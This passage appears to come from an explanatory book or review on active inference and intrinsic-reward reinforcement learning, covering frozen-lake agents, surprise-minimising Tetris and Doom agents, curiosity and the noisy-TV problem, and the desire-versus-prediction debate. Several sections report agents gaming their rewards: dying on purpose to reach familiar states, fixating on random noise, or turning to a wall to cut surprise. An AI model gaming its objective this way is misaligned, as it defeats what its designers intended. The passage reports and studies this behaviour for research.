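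An active-inference agent can receive this goal as a prior preference. The designers gave the Frisbee a log preference of 4 nats and the hole −4, so the agent's prior made the Frisbee e⁸, or about 3,000, times as probable. A second agent, the "null" agent, had no preferences. The designers compared these two with three reinforcement-learning agents. Two used Q-learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error how much future reward to expect from each move in each square. The third was a Bayesian agent that kept probabilities for how the lake worked and where the reward lay, and planned with samples drawn from them. Each agent played 500 episodes in each of 200 runs, first on a lake that stayed the same and then on one where the Frisbee and the hole changed places five times.

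| Agent | Average score, fixed lake | Average score, changing lake |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference with preferences | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Q-learning, constant exploration | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Q-learning, declining exploration | 80.4 | 65.1 |
| Active inference without preferences | 50.0 | 50.2 |

The second column favours active inference, but we can learn little from it about rewards and preferences. After the first swap, the reinforcement learners did badly for about 40 episodes, while the active-inference agent recovered after one. Its designers had told it that the lake had two possible arrangements, so it could infer from a single fall that the other one now held. The reinforcement learners had to unlearn what they knew and start again. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian reinforcement learner with additional design choices might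 do as well.

In a further experiment on the fixed lake, which isolates the goal better, Sajid and colleagues gave the reinforcement learners various rewards and gave the active-inference agent preferences with the same relative weights. The Bayesian learner and the active-inference agent then behaved almost identically. With a reward only for the Frisbee, they scored 99.7 and 99.5 and took about three moves, the fewest possible. With only a penalty for the hole, both scored zero. They knew the hole might be in either of two squares and had no reason to visit the Frisbee, so they avoided both squares until time ran out. The researchers call this an implicit equivalence, and later work has made the relation between preferences and reward exact under stated conditions.

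The null agent found the Frisbee half the time because it had no preference between the two squares, either of which would show it how the lake was arranged. Curiosity alone can get an agent moving, but the lake never changed, so once this agent knew the arrangement, it had little left to find out and its behaviour lost its purpose.

### Agents that came to like holes

In the last set of experiments, Sajid and colleagues let the agents learn. The first agent had no preferences and could learn only which outcome to expect in each square. It explored efficiently, without going back over squares it had already seen, and kept finding new routes in later episodes.

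They then let agents learn preferences instead. Each agent keeps a count, starting at one, for each kind of outcome at each step of the episode, and outcomes that occur more often become more strongly preferred. Some agents repeatedly fell into the hole and came to seek it, while others did the same with the Frisbee. The agents that sought holes had started with no preference against them and had come across them first. Sajid and colleagues describe the agent as observing its own behaviour and concluding, "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes".

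The arithmetic resembles that of the butterfly that learned to expect the dark. Suppose there are three possible outcomes at the fourth step: a good score, a bad one and a neutral one. Each starts with a count of 1, so each has a preference of one third and a log preference of −1.10. The agent then falls into the hole at that step in ten episodes in a row. The bad score now has a count of 11 out of 13, and its log preference has risen to −0.17. The log preference for the Frisbee's good score has dropped to −2.56, although the agent has never had a Frisbee and has learned nothing bad about them. The eleventh fall is therefore more rewarding than the first, even though it is outwardly identical.

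The preferences in this experiment therefore pass the test for belief-dependent reward, while the fixed preferences of 4 and −4 do not. Both kinds of agent use the same mathematics to choose their moves, but they differ in whether experience can change the numbers that represent the goal.

Agents that learned about the lake and their own preferences together explored at first, then settled down. After five trials, one such agent went straight to the hole. Sajid and colleagues count this as a success because the agent had found a consistent way of behaving, and the ultimate aim in active inference is to "maintain a coherent phenotype and persist over time". They concede that anyone who wanted an agent to solve a particular task would not want it to develop ulterior motives.

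Falling through the ice does not seem to help a creature persist. The agent persists because the program puts it back at the start after every fall. On a real lake, the first fall might well kill it, so the survivors would be creatures that had never learned to prefer falling. Familiar things tend to be good for an animal because it has survived long enough to become familiar with them. An artificial agent that restarts after every disaster has no such link between familiarity and benefit, and this will also matter for agents whose only reward is familiarity.

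### Where engineers get preferences now

Most recent agents do not learn their preferences freely. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) say that designers generally have to specify preferences in advance because these agents usually cannot learn what they should do. They conclude that specifying a preference distribution "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function".

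They also found that the way preferences are specified matters a good deal, even on another three-by-three grid. Their agents had to get from the top left corner to the bottom right in four moves. Some had a "hard" preference for one square, and others a "soft" one that also gave some weight to nearby squares. Some were given a single preference for the whole journey, and others a different one for each step, which traced out a route. All ten agents with hard preferences for each step reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards, and they stuck to the one route they had found. Agents given only the final goal failed much more often, but together they found all six shortest routes and learned more about the grid.

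Agents without a route also tended to favour plans that they had hardly ever tried and that did not lead to the goal. Active inference partly scores a plan by its risk, the divergence between where the agent believes the plan will take it and where it prefers to be. Suppose the preference is 0.92 for the corner and 0.01 for each of the other eight squares. A plan that the agent believes, with a probability of 0.92, will end in one particular wrong square has a risk of 4.11 nats. If the agent knows nothing about a plan and considers all nine squares equally likely, the risk is 1.91 nats. Some of this difference is reasonable, since an unknown plan might work, but most of it arises because a vague belief diverges less from a sharp preference than a sharp belief in the wrong place does. So even when a designer fixes the preferences completely, the agent's score for a plan depends on how ignorant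 the agent is. Torresan and colleagues point out that the term meant to represent the goal therefore pushes the agent to try neglected plans.

In other current designs the preference is easy to replace. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (Pazem, Krumm and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent with two preference distributions, one for learning about the world and one for a task. During learning, the agent is rewarded only for predicting accurately. Afterwards, someone can choose any observation as the target, and the agent uses the model it already has to work out how to reach it. Sending the 2009 car somewhere else would require building another training world and retraining the agent, because its goal and its knowledge of motion were the same set of numbers. Pazem and colleagues note that an animal's preferences might be genetic, socially learned or otherwise acquired, but for an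 artificial agent they encode the task.

Larger systems often use the reward that the task already supplies. Torresan and colleagues describe the common practice of treating reward as one more observation and preferring high values of it. *AXIOM* (2025) presents an active-inference agent that learns to play ten simple video games, each within 10,000 steps, and outperforms popular reinforcement-learning systems over that short period. The game sends the agent a reward with the picture at every step, and the agent learns to predict which collisions and movements bring reward. The game still sets the number of points for catching a ball, just as the charger set the reward for plugging in.

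De Vries, writing for engineers in 2026, presents the arrangement more favourably. In his account, a preference model inside the agent's generative model removes the need for a separate layer of reward design, and the agent learns the parameters of its models from experience. But he says his discussion assumes that a practitioner specifies the preference model. Ideally, he says, the practitioner would state only high-level requirements, such as the condition in which a cleaning robot should leave a room, and the agent would learn the rest. That would save labour, though someone would still have to define "clean". He admits that the engineering case for active inference as a whole remains largely unvalidated.

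Agents that learn preferences now tend to learn them from selected examples. Nguyen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret*, gave a simulated robot five episodes of expert demonstration. The robot uses these and its own successful attempts to learn to predict what a good attempt would look like from its present position. Failed attempts do not count towards its preferences, so a robot that kept dropping things would not learn to prefer dropping them, unlike the agents on the lake, which learned to prefer holes.

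The robot then uses the learned preference to calculate its reward. At each imagined step, it predicts the task's reward for its own movement and for the preferred one. It subtracts the shortfall, which Nguyen and colleagues call "preference regret", from the first prediction and adds a very small bonus for uncertainty. Leaving the bonus aside, if the robot predicts 0.6 for its own movement and 0.7 for the preferred one, the shortfall is 0.1 and the movement earns 0.5. If the robot later learns that a good attempt would have earned 1.0, the shortfall grows to 0.4 and the same movement earns only 0.2. The task's own reward for the movement is still 0.6, but the robot's reward has fallen because it has learned that a better result is possible.

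## Tetris without a score: agents rewarded for familiar states

The agents on the frozen lake could learn preferences or receive them from their designers. Glen Berseth and colleagues removed preferences altogether. In *SMiRL* (surprise minimising reinforcement learning), an agent's only reward is for being in a familiar state. Agents with this reward learned to play Tetris well without receiving a score.

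### A reward that depends on where the agent has been

The agent starts each episode with an empty memory. As it goes along, it fits a density model to the states it has seen so far in that episode, and the model gives a probability to every state it might meet. When the agent reaches a state s, its reward is

r = ln p(s)

which is the negative of its surprise. It then adds s to its memory and updates the model. In the basic version, only the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, carries over to the next episode.

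Suppose a world has only two states, inside a shelter and outside it. After ten steps, one robot has been inside nine times and another only once. On the eleventh step, both go inside. Each robot's model adds one to both counts so no state has a probability of zero. The first robot's model gives being inside a probability of (9 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 0.83, and its reward is −0.18. The second robot's model gives it (1 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 0.17, and its reward is −1.79.

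The two robots get different rewards even though the shelter, the action and the observation are the same for both. The reward is therefore not a function of the world's state alone and, by the test set out earlier, it depends on belief. As with the butterfly in the dark room, the second robot's reward also rises if it stays where it is.

### Putting the model into the state

Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms are designed for a fixed reward function. If a robot could see only its surroundings, going inside would give different rewards at different times, and the robot could not tell why. Berseth and colleagues solve this with an augmented state, which contains the ordinary state, the parameters of the density model and the number of steps so far. One robot is then in the state "inside, nine earlier visits, ten steps" and the other in "inside, one earlier visit, ten steps". These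 are different states, so they can have different rewards, while the reward for each stays fixed. The step count is included because a new observation changes the model more when the model is based on fewer earlier observations.

The model's parameters also change by a fixed rule, so the enlarged problem is an ordinary MDP and the usual algorithms work on it. The agent can also take its own future expectations into account. For example, it can learn that staying inside for a long time will make being inside more rewarding.

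Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, apply the same method to other rewards that change with experience, such as bonuses for visiting rarely seen states. They argue that without this method, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), because it cannot observe what determines its own reward. Their agents explored better when they could observe this information.

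The augmented state makes the reward a fixed function by counting the agent's model as part of the world, which the test does not allow. Defining reward on beliefs in general has the same effect. Nor can the model be treated as simply a fact about the world's past, because its record of where the agent has been can be false. Before the first move of one experiment, Berseth and colleagues filled the agent's memory with Tetris boards it had never met in play, which showed a box or a checkerboard, and the agent arranged its pieces to match. Planting memories amounts to replacing the agent, but the experiment still shows that the agent pursues what its model contains, whether or not it happened.

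### Tetris, fireballs and a cliff

The Tetris board was four squares wide and ten high, and each piece covered three squares. For each square, the model kept the proportion of past boards on which that square was full. It treated the squares as independent, so the reward was a sum of forty logarithms. Suppose every square has been in its usual condition, full or empty, on 90 per cent of past boards. A board with all forty squares as usual earns −4.2, and one with five unusual squares earns −15.2. Blocks that pile up fill squares that are usually empty, and clearing rows empties them again.

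After 3,000 epochs of training, the agent played almost perfectly and did not lose. It did as well as an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. That penalty comes only at the end of a game, whereas the reward for familiarity comes with every piece. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) later repeated the result in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* and also found that familiarity was a better training signal than the game's reward.

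Berseth and colleagues compared their agent with two agents rewarded for novelty. One used the method of *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), which rewards an agent for failing to predict the results of its actions. The other used random network distillation (RND), from *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). This agent is trained to predict the output of a fixed neural network with random weights and is rewarded for its error, which is high for observations unlike those it has trained on. In Tetris, both agents made increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing the blocks, and their scores fell over time.

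The results were similar in two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, where enemies throw fireballs. The surprise-minimising agent learned to dodge, since an explosion is an unusual sight. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself against the ground at the edge, and on a pedestal it kept its balance while objects flew at it. Agents rewarded for novelty jumped off both the cliff and the pedestal. Adding the familiarity reward to an ordinary task reward also made a humanoid learn to walk faster and fall less often.

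The haunted house was a harder test because the agent had to accept more surprise early to have less later. Enemies chase it through a building, and a safe room lies beyond doors that change position in every episode. Suppose the agent earns −2 a step while running from the enemies, −5 while searching for the doors and −0.5 in the safe room. Running for 100 steps earns −200, while 20 steps of searching and 80 in the safe room earn −140. The trained agent did search, and its surprise was higher early in the episode and much lower later. But it found the safe room only after the researchers added a bonus for visiting new places, because without the bonus it hadn't explored enough to discover the room.

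The researchers also had to stop the agents from losing on purpose. In Doom, agents learned to die as soon as possible, because dying took them back to a familiar starting position. In Tetris, they quickly stacked the pieces in a single tower. Familiarity is a log probability, which in Tetris can never be positive, so a short game also loses less reward than a long one. At −4 a step, losing after 10 steps gives a total of −40, while playing for 500 gives −2,000. The researchers made the Doom player invulnerable during training and let each Tetris episode continue on an empty board after a loss. "Without any reward" accurately describes the training signal, but the designers had already ruled out the option that scored highest under it. As on the frozen lake, the agent's reward did not make death worse than any other familiar event.

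### Restless games and quiet ones

Berseth and colleagues expect their method to work only in environments they call unstable, where unexpected things happen whatever the agent does. Tetris is unstable because pieces keep falling. In a stable environment, little happens unless the agent acts, so it can keep its surprise low by doing nothing, as in the dark room problem.

To measure the difference, they estimated the entropy of the states visited by a surprise minimiser, by an RND agent and by an agent that acted at random. The table gives each trained agent's entropy minus the random agent's, and the sum of the two differences. A negative sum indicates an unstable game.

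| Game | RND minus random | SMiRL minus random | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, *Defend the Line* | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Space Invaders | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

In Tetris, seeking novelty adds almost no variety beyond that of random play, while avoiding surprise removes a good deal. The reverse is true in Berzerk. Summing the two changes in entropy is a crude way to classify games, though. The surprise minimiser lowered entropy more in Gravitar than in Tetris, but Gravitar counts as stable because the novelty seeker raised entropy by even more. In River Raid the surprise minimiser ended up with more entropy than random play, so the figures partly reflect how well the agents learned.

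Even in an unstable game, keeping surprise low can have little to do with playing well. Hugessen and colleagues found that in a simplified Space Invaders, an agent trained on the score met about as much surprise as one acting at random. In a maze, where only the agent moves, their surprise minimiser stood still.

### Choosing what the agent sees

An agent can be surprised only by what it observes. Berseth and colleagues point out that adding or removing a kind of observation changes how surprised the agent is, and so how it behaves. They suggest that designers could use this to set tasks. A robot that senses only temperature would take shelter from a cold wind but might stay out in a warm thunderstorm. Choosing the sensors therefore sets part of the agent's goal, even though nobody has written a reward function for the task.

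The choice matters most when the agent sees only part of its world. Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, put agents in a building where some rooms were empty and others had lights that changed colour at random. The agents could see only a small area around them. Surprise minimisers stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face a wall. Facing the wall does nothing to the lights, but it lowers the agent's surprise as effectively as switching them off. (An agent that could falsify its own inputs would not even need the wall.)

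The agent in *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) instead estimates the hidden state of the world, including things out of view, and tries to keep the entropy of those estimates low. An agent facing a wall is still uncertain about what is behind it, so it has a reason to look there and then control what it finds.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

A curious agent earns more when it is surprised. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, gave agents the reward

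r = −ln p(next observation | present observation, action)

and nothing else, in 54 environments. (They predicted a compressed version of the observation and used the squared error as the surprise.) Depending on the compression, the agents outscored random play in 70 or 75 per cent of the Atari games. Burda and colleagues think this may be because game designers arrange levels so that a player who makes progress keeps seeing new things.

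These agents avoided dying because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. The surprise minimisers sought death for the same reason.

The two rewards are not exact opposites, however. A curious agent compares an event with everything it has learned, while a surprise minimiser compares it with the current episode. Their models also differ. If a lamp strictly alternates between on and off, a curious agent soon predicts each change and gets no reward from it. The surprise minimiser's model records only that the lamp is on half the time, so its reward stays at ln 0.5, or −0.69.

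Curiosity rewards also depend on belief. A new corridor gives a high reward at first and a lower one as the agent learns to predict it, although the corridor stays the same. The agent then moves on to the next corridor. But some things never become predictable. If a television jumps to one of eight channels at random whenever the agent presses a button, even a perfect model gives each channel a probability of one eighth. Every press gives a reward of about ln 8, or 2.08 nats, for as long as the agent keeps pressing. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this "noisy-TV problem" to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, and the 2017 curiosity paper gives moving leaves as a natural example.

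Burda and colleagues put the television in a maze of nine rooms, where agents had to find a goal with curiosity to help them explore. With the television and an action that changed its channel, the agents learned far more slowly, although some eventually reached the goal reliably. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports a cleaner test on a grid of 900 squares. Half of them always showed the same pattern of 200 pixels, and the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. An agent rewarded for prediction error finished with an average error of 7.11 on the learnable half. It had learned almost nothing, since blind guessing gives an error of about 7.07 on the random half.

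A second agent in that test was rewarded for reducing its error, and finished at 2.94. Schmidhuber had proposed this remedy in 1991. It works because watching static never improves the agent's predictions. RND instead has the agent predict the output of a network that always gives the same output for the same input, so the target has no randomness. But new static is still a new input, and Fickinger and colleagues found that the flashing rooms distracted their RND agents too.

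*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classifies television-watching as reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. To prevent this, it proposes rewarding the agent when its prediction error rises and penalising it when the error falls. The agent then gains reward only once for turning to the television, and loses that reward when it looks away.

An agent can fall into the trap without mistaking noise for something it could learn. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, October 2026) describes a machine with a display and an alarm that may ring one day. At the start, the agent chooses between two permanent modes. One reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches the display off. The other keeps the display running, though the agent already fully understands its random behaviour. The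 first observation carries 1.39 nats of surprise in either mode, but the running display adds 0.69 nats every time it changes, so an agent that maximises surprise always chooses the display. Viteri and colleagues prove that this holds however patient the agent is, and that a standard bonus for rarely seen observations leads to the same choice over any period of 64 steps or more.

### Agents that do both

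Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, observe that each kind of agent relies on an assumption about its environment, since seeking surprise makes sense where little happens by itself and avoiding it makes sense where a lot does. A household robot may face both conditions, with dull chores on most days and a fire on another. Adding the two rewards would not help, because they would partly cancel and leave a weaker version of one or the other. Their agent instead learns two sets of skills, one for raising surprise and one for lowering it, and switches from one to the other halfway through every episode. When later trained on specific tasks from a standard benchmark, it did better than earlier methods that only sought surprise.

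Fickinger and colleagues had turned the conflict into a game in which two policies take turns controlling one body. The Control policy earns ln p, which is higher for more familiar observations, and the Explore policy earns the negative of what Control earns on Control's next turn. Explore gains little by stopping in front of a television if Control can walk away, so it must look for places that are hard to leave. In the building with the flashing lights, the pair visited all the rooms, and Control eventually learned to lock a door to keep Explore away from the lights. The proof that this method covers the whole environment assumes that the agent can always reach a calm state within one turn.

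Hugessen and colleagues give the agent a simple learning rule that picks one of the two rewards before each episode. Afterwards, the rule scores its choice by how far the entropy of the agent's states differed, in either direction, from that of a random agent. If random play has an entropy of 100, an agent that lowers it to 60 scores 0.4 and one that raises it to 110 scores 0.1, so the rule comes to favour the reward that lowers entropy.

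In one of their games, butterflies flew at random. Catching them removes moving objects from the scene, so a surprise minimiser catches them and a surprise seeker avoids them. On a large map with few butterflies, the adaptive agent learned to catch them. When the researchers filled the same map with butterflies, even a random agent caught many, and the adaptive agent could make more difference by avoiding them. Each catch scored one point on both maps, but the agent's own reward changed sign when the map was crowded.

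Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, object that switching changes the agent's learning target even when the environment stays the same. They propose a single reward called PRIME, the information the agent expects to gain about how the world works, minus a penalty for randomness that no learning could remove. The agent should explore whatever it doesn't yet understand and, once it understands a place, prefer moves with less random outcomes there. They tested it on small versions of the butterfly game and the maze. The maze figures are the best rates at which agents reached the exit, averaged over 20 episodes.

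| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best rate of reaching the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| RND | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the task's own reward | 4.11 | 0.93 |

SMiRL fails in the maze, as expected. PRIME copes with both games, but so does RND, an older and simpler method that does better in the maze. In practice, PRIME estimates information gain with a count of past visits. Furutanpey and Dustdar leave a comparison with the switching methods to future work. As of 2026, researchers have a clearer theory of when each reward fails than they had in 2019, but the new evidence for combined rewards comes from two 10-by-10 grids.

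By the end of training in the maze, PRIME agents reached the exit in only 4 per cent of episodes, and all the other agents without a task reward were reaching it less often than before or had never found it. Of the 15 agents trained on the task's own reward, 14 still reached it every time. The exit never moved, but once the PRIME agents had learned the maze, going there no longer earned them any reward.

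## A thirsty animal and contaminated water: expectation or desire

The PRIME agents gave up on an exit that had not got any worse, but sometimes learning gives an agent a good reason to stop. Suppose a donkey drinks from the same trough whenever it is thirsty, then learns that the water is contaminated and stops drinking there.

Most people would say that the donkey wants water and has changed its beliefs about the trough. Some defenders of the free-energy principle recognise only one kind of state, prediction, so for them the donkey drinks because it predicts that it drinks when thirsty. Its goal and its knowledge are then the same thing, as they were for the car on the hill. These defenders must explain how the donkey can stop drinking for a good reason without also stopping for bad ones.

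### Desires as strong predictions

Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume hold that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, explain that the two are usually told apart by their direction of fit. If the donkey believes that the trough is full and finds it empty, it ought to change its belief. If it wants a full trough and finds an empty one, its desire isn't mistaken, and it has a reason to change its situation, perhaps by walking to another trough.

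The philosopher Andy Clark argues in *Beyond desire?* (2019) that a single construct can serve as both expectation and desire. In Clark's view, desires are webs of prior "beliefs" that shape an agent's predictions, and some of those predictions bring about actions. The donkey predicts the sensations it would have if it were already drinking, including signals from the muscles of a lowered neck. Because those sensations are missing, its reflexes move its body until they arrive. This works only if the donkey gives the prediction high precision. Otherwise it would accept that its head is up and revise the prediction.

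Clark and his co-authors made the same case in their reply on the dark room. Van de Cruys and colleagues call direction of fit "a constant negotiation", and the outcome depends on the precision of each expectation. That precision comes from evolution, habit and other people. In a hunger striker, an expectation learned from a political movement temporarily has more precision than the expectation of being fed. They also cite placebo treatments, where a confident expectation of relief can alter pain responses as far down as the spinal cord. This is evidence that predictions can change the body, but not that wanting relief is only expecting it.

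### Klein's dilemma

Colin Klein argued in *What do predictive coders want?* that purely predictive accounts of motivation fail, and he developed the argument further in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021). Junker and colleagues present the argument using the case of contaminated water.

The prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink" can make the donkey drink only if the donkey keeps the prediction while it is thirsty and not drinking. An ordinary belief would soon weaken, because every thirsty hour without a drink would be evidence against it, so the prediction must resist evidence. But the donkey ought to stop drinking the water once it is contaminated, which means the prediction must also change in response to evidence.

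Suppose the donkey learns by counting, as the butterfly in the dark room did. If it has drunk on nine of the ten occasions when it was thirsty, its probability of drinking when thirsty is 0.9. In a drought, that probability falls to one half after only eight dry occasions, and the donkey begins to treat thirst as normal. If its expectation is instead as firm as one based on 9,900 drinks in 10,000 occasions, eight dry occasions barely change it. But if the water then goes bad, the donkey would have to be thirsty and abstain 9,800 times before the probability fell to one half, and until then the expectation would keep driving it to drink. An intermediate count would make the donkey slower to accept thirst only by making it slower to stop drinking bad water, because the count records whether the donkey drank and not whether drinking did it any good.

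An obvious repair is to add an exception: "unless the water is contaminated, I drink when I am thirsty". The donkey would then also need exceptions for scalding water and for a wolf beside the trough. It would even need an exception to the first exception, for when it is about to die of thirst. Junker and colleagues find it highly implausible that animals carry such lists, or that they are born with expectations to suit nearly every situation. An animal with separate desires has an easier task, because it can leave its other beliefs alone and come to prefer a different source of water. Klein's argument builds on the philosopher David Lewis's view that any set of values can go with any set of beliefs.

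Van de Cruys and colleagues answer an earlier version of this worry by saying that the agent's model also includes expectations about when to act and when to revise. This places the rule for choosing between them in the model without specifying the rule. They add that the choice depends on how confident the agent is that it can attain the expected state. But contamination doesn't make drinking any harder, since the donkey can still reach the trough and swallow.

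Klein's case is not decisive, however, because the donkey may still want to be well watered and healthy, as it did before, and have learned that the trough's water is bad for donkeys. A defender of predictions could therefore say that the donkey's expectation of good health is stubborn, while its beliefs about the trough change freely. This would work, but the donkey would then need to compare the likely results of different actions with the state it stubbornly expects, and to protect that one expectation from the evidence that revises all the others.

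### Wanting one thing and expecting another

Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, describe a difficulty for predictive theories that appears even in a single movement. Someone reaching for a mug has a hand in one place and wants it in another, and one state cannot represent both. In these theories, the brain predicts that the hand is already on the mug and reduces the precision of incoming signals until the prediction comes true. Precision in these models is zero-sum, so if the prediction has nine tenths of the weight, the evidence has only one tenth. Yet people can watch their moving hand and correct its path when something disturbs it, which would be difficult if they were largely ignoring evidence of where it was.

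Yon and colleagues accept that predictions may well generate the commands that drive muscles, and that some levels of the brain's hierarchy may not separate beliefs from desires. They object only to the claim that no level separates them.

They also cite clinical evidence that wanting something is different from expecting to enjoy it. People addicted to a drug may expect no pleasure from it and still feel a strong compulsion to take it, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel urges to perform actions they believe will have no effect. These cases are weaker evidence against Clark, who could say that the addicted person strongly predicts taking the drug and separately predicts not enjoying it.

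That defence faces what Sun and Firestone call the "pessimistic prediction" problem. Someone going out may predict that they will drink too much, and so take less cash or ask friends to keep watch. If strong predictions were self-fulfilling, this one should lead to more drinking, and friends who hear it should buy rounds to reduce their own prediction errors. Replying that people don't know what they really predict would imply that they are remarkably ignorant of their own minds.

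We act to fulfil some predictions and to prevent others. Precision alone doesn't explain the difference, since we can be very confident that a disaster is coming and still try to prevent it. Defenders of the free-energy account call the predictions we act to fulfil "optimistic". Sun and Firestone object that a prediction is optimistic only relative to what someone wants. A forecast of a day of solitary meditation is optimistic for an ascetic but gloomy for someone hoping for a feast. We can't appeal to evolution to decide which predictions count as optimistic, because the ascetic has given up much of what evolution favours.

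### Two versions of the theory

Junker and colleagues argue that both sides have treated two theories as one. In the earlier theory, which they call optimistic predictive processing, an agent has no separate desires. It has stubborn predictions of good outcomes and acts to make them true. The car that learned to expect journeys up the hill is an agent of this kind.

The later version, preference predictive processing, dates from a 2015 paper by Friston and others that introduced expected free energy, the score an agent gives to each course of action. These agents usually store three probability tables. A gives the observations to expect in each hidden state of the world, B gives the states each action leads to, and C gives the preferred outcomes. The agent uses the standard equations to revise A and B after each observation, while C usually stays the same.

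Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers seeing red in a world where everything turns out to be blue. The agent learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. It therefore has a preference that guides its actions, that it does not revise to match the world, and that it can keep while its beliefs change. In their view, a state needs only these features to work as a desire.

Suppose the donkey's preferences are 0.90 for being refreshed, 0.09 for staying thirsty and 0.01 for being sick, with logarithms of −0.11, −2.41 and −4.61. At first it believes that drinking from the trough has a 0.95 probability of refreshing it and a 0.05 probability of making it sick. After the discovery, it changes those probabilities to 0.20 and 0.80. The table shows the average log preference for each plan, which is the part of expected free energy that concerns the goal.

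| Plan | Before the discovery | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Drink from the trough | −0.33 | −3.71 |
| Stay away and remain thirsty | −2.41 | −2.41 |

The donkey stops drinking even though its three preferences have not changed. A drought would not weaken them either, because thirst affects the donkey's beliefs about the weather, not its preference for being refreshed.

The two versions therefore give belief different roles in reward. In the optimistic version, the donkey's reward is how well events match its expectation. A long drought lowers that expectation and makes each thirsty hour less costly, much as the dark became less costly to the butterfly, so this reward depends on belief. Making the expectation immune to evidence would stop that, but the donkey would then go on drinking contaminated water. In the preference version, being sick is worth −4.61 whatever the donkey believes.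 Belief affects only its estimate of how likely sickness is, just as the corridor robot's belief affected only its expected payment from the charger. (Expected free energy also rewards information, and that part does depend on belief.)

Some of the theory's proponents reject this reading. A 2022 textbook by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston describes a preference as simply a belief about what the agent expects to do and encounter. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" in this literature means any probability distribution, and that calling a distribution a belief does not settle its direction of fit. The direction depends on how the agent uses the distribution. The agent revises table A when the table fails to match the world, but it uses table C to choose how to act on the world.

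This reply holds only if the agent updates its preferences differently from its beliefs. The agents on the frozen lake did not, since they learned to prefer whatever happened to them most often. Junker and colleagues compare them to a visitor in an Italian village who orders at random from the only menu, happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes, and concludes that it must be a favourite. Such a diner comes to like and expect the same dish, and cannot like one dish while expecting another. Real diners can often tell from a single mouthful whether they like something. A donkey that preferred the trough because it had drunk there a thousand times would hardly be put off by one bout of sickness.

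*On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) makes expectation and desire hard to separate in another way, by giving agents preferences about their own beliefs. Such a donkey might prefer to believe that its trough is clean. If it found evidence of contamination, it would weigh the appeal of that belief against a penalty for departing from what it previously thought. Even if the preference never changed, part of the donkey's reward would depend directly on what it believed.

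### Parsimony or completeness

Junker and colleagues conclude that the theory's defenders must choose between keeping a single kind of state and accepting desires. Keeping a single kind of state preserves the simplicity that attracted many people to the theory, but makes it hard to explain how animals learn new values. Accepting desires lets the theory explain more, but makes it look much like reinforcement learning and Bayesian decision theory, which both represent probabilities and values separately. Yon and colleagues had reached a similar view. They thought that models which plan ahead might bring the distinction back, but that the aim of explaining everything by error minimisation would then be only partly achieved.

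One of Junker and colleagues' arguments for this choice is weaker than the rest. They use the example of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally attractive bales of hay, and say that optimistic predictions cannot break the tie when both predictions have the same precision. A little noise in the donkey's brain would break it. They answer that noise removes the tie instead of explaining how an animal chooses despite it, but it is not clear that real animals ever face an exact tie.

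The choice may also be easier than it sounds. Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer argued in 2022 that active-inference models already fit the ordinary way of talking about desire. As Junker and colleagues report their argument, certain terms in expected free energy play the role of desires, including their direction of fit, and one can still say that an organism has desires while describing it with the free-energy principle. The two groups agree about what the later models contain. But Junker and colleagues also want a way of learning values that differs from updating beliefs, and showing that the models fit everyday talk of desire does not provide one.

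The free-energy principle itself does not rule out desires either. In its cautious "as if" form, it places no limits on the mechanism inside a system, which might include desires in a donkey but not in an oil drop. Friston and Clark have both discussed the denial of goals and rewards, under the name "desert landscape". That denial follows only from a stronger reading, on which minimising free energy is the whole mechanism.

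Some researchers do not accept that desires need a separate place in the theory. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, favour an account in which the brain gives certain predictions priority, and *Born to Act* argues that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary. Such accounts still need to explain what gives one prediction priority over another, and why that priority should change as soon as the water is contaminated.

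### Thirst and the body

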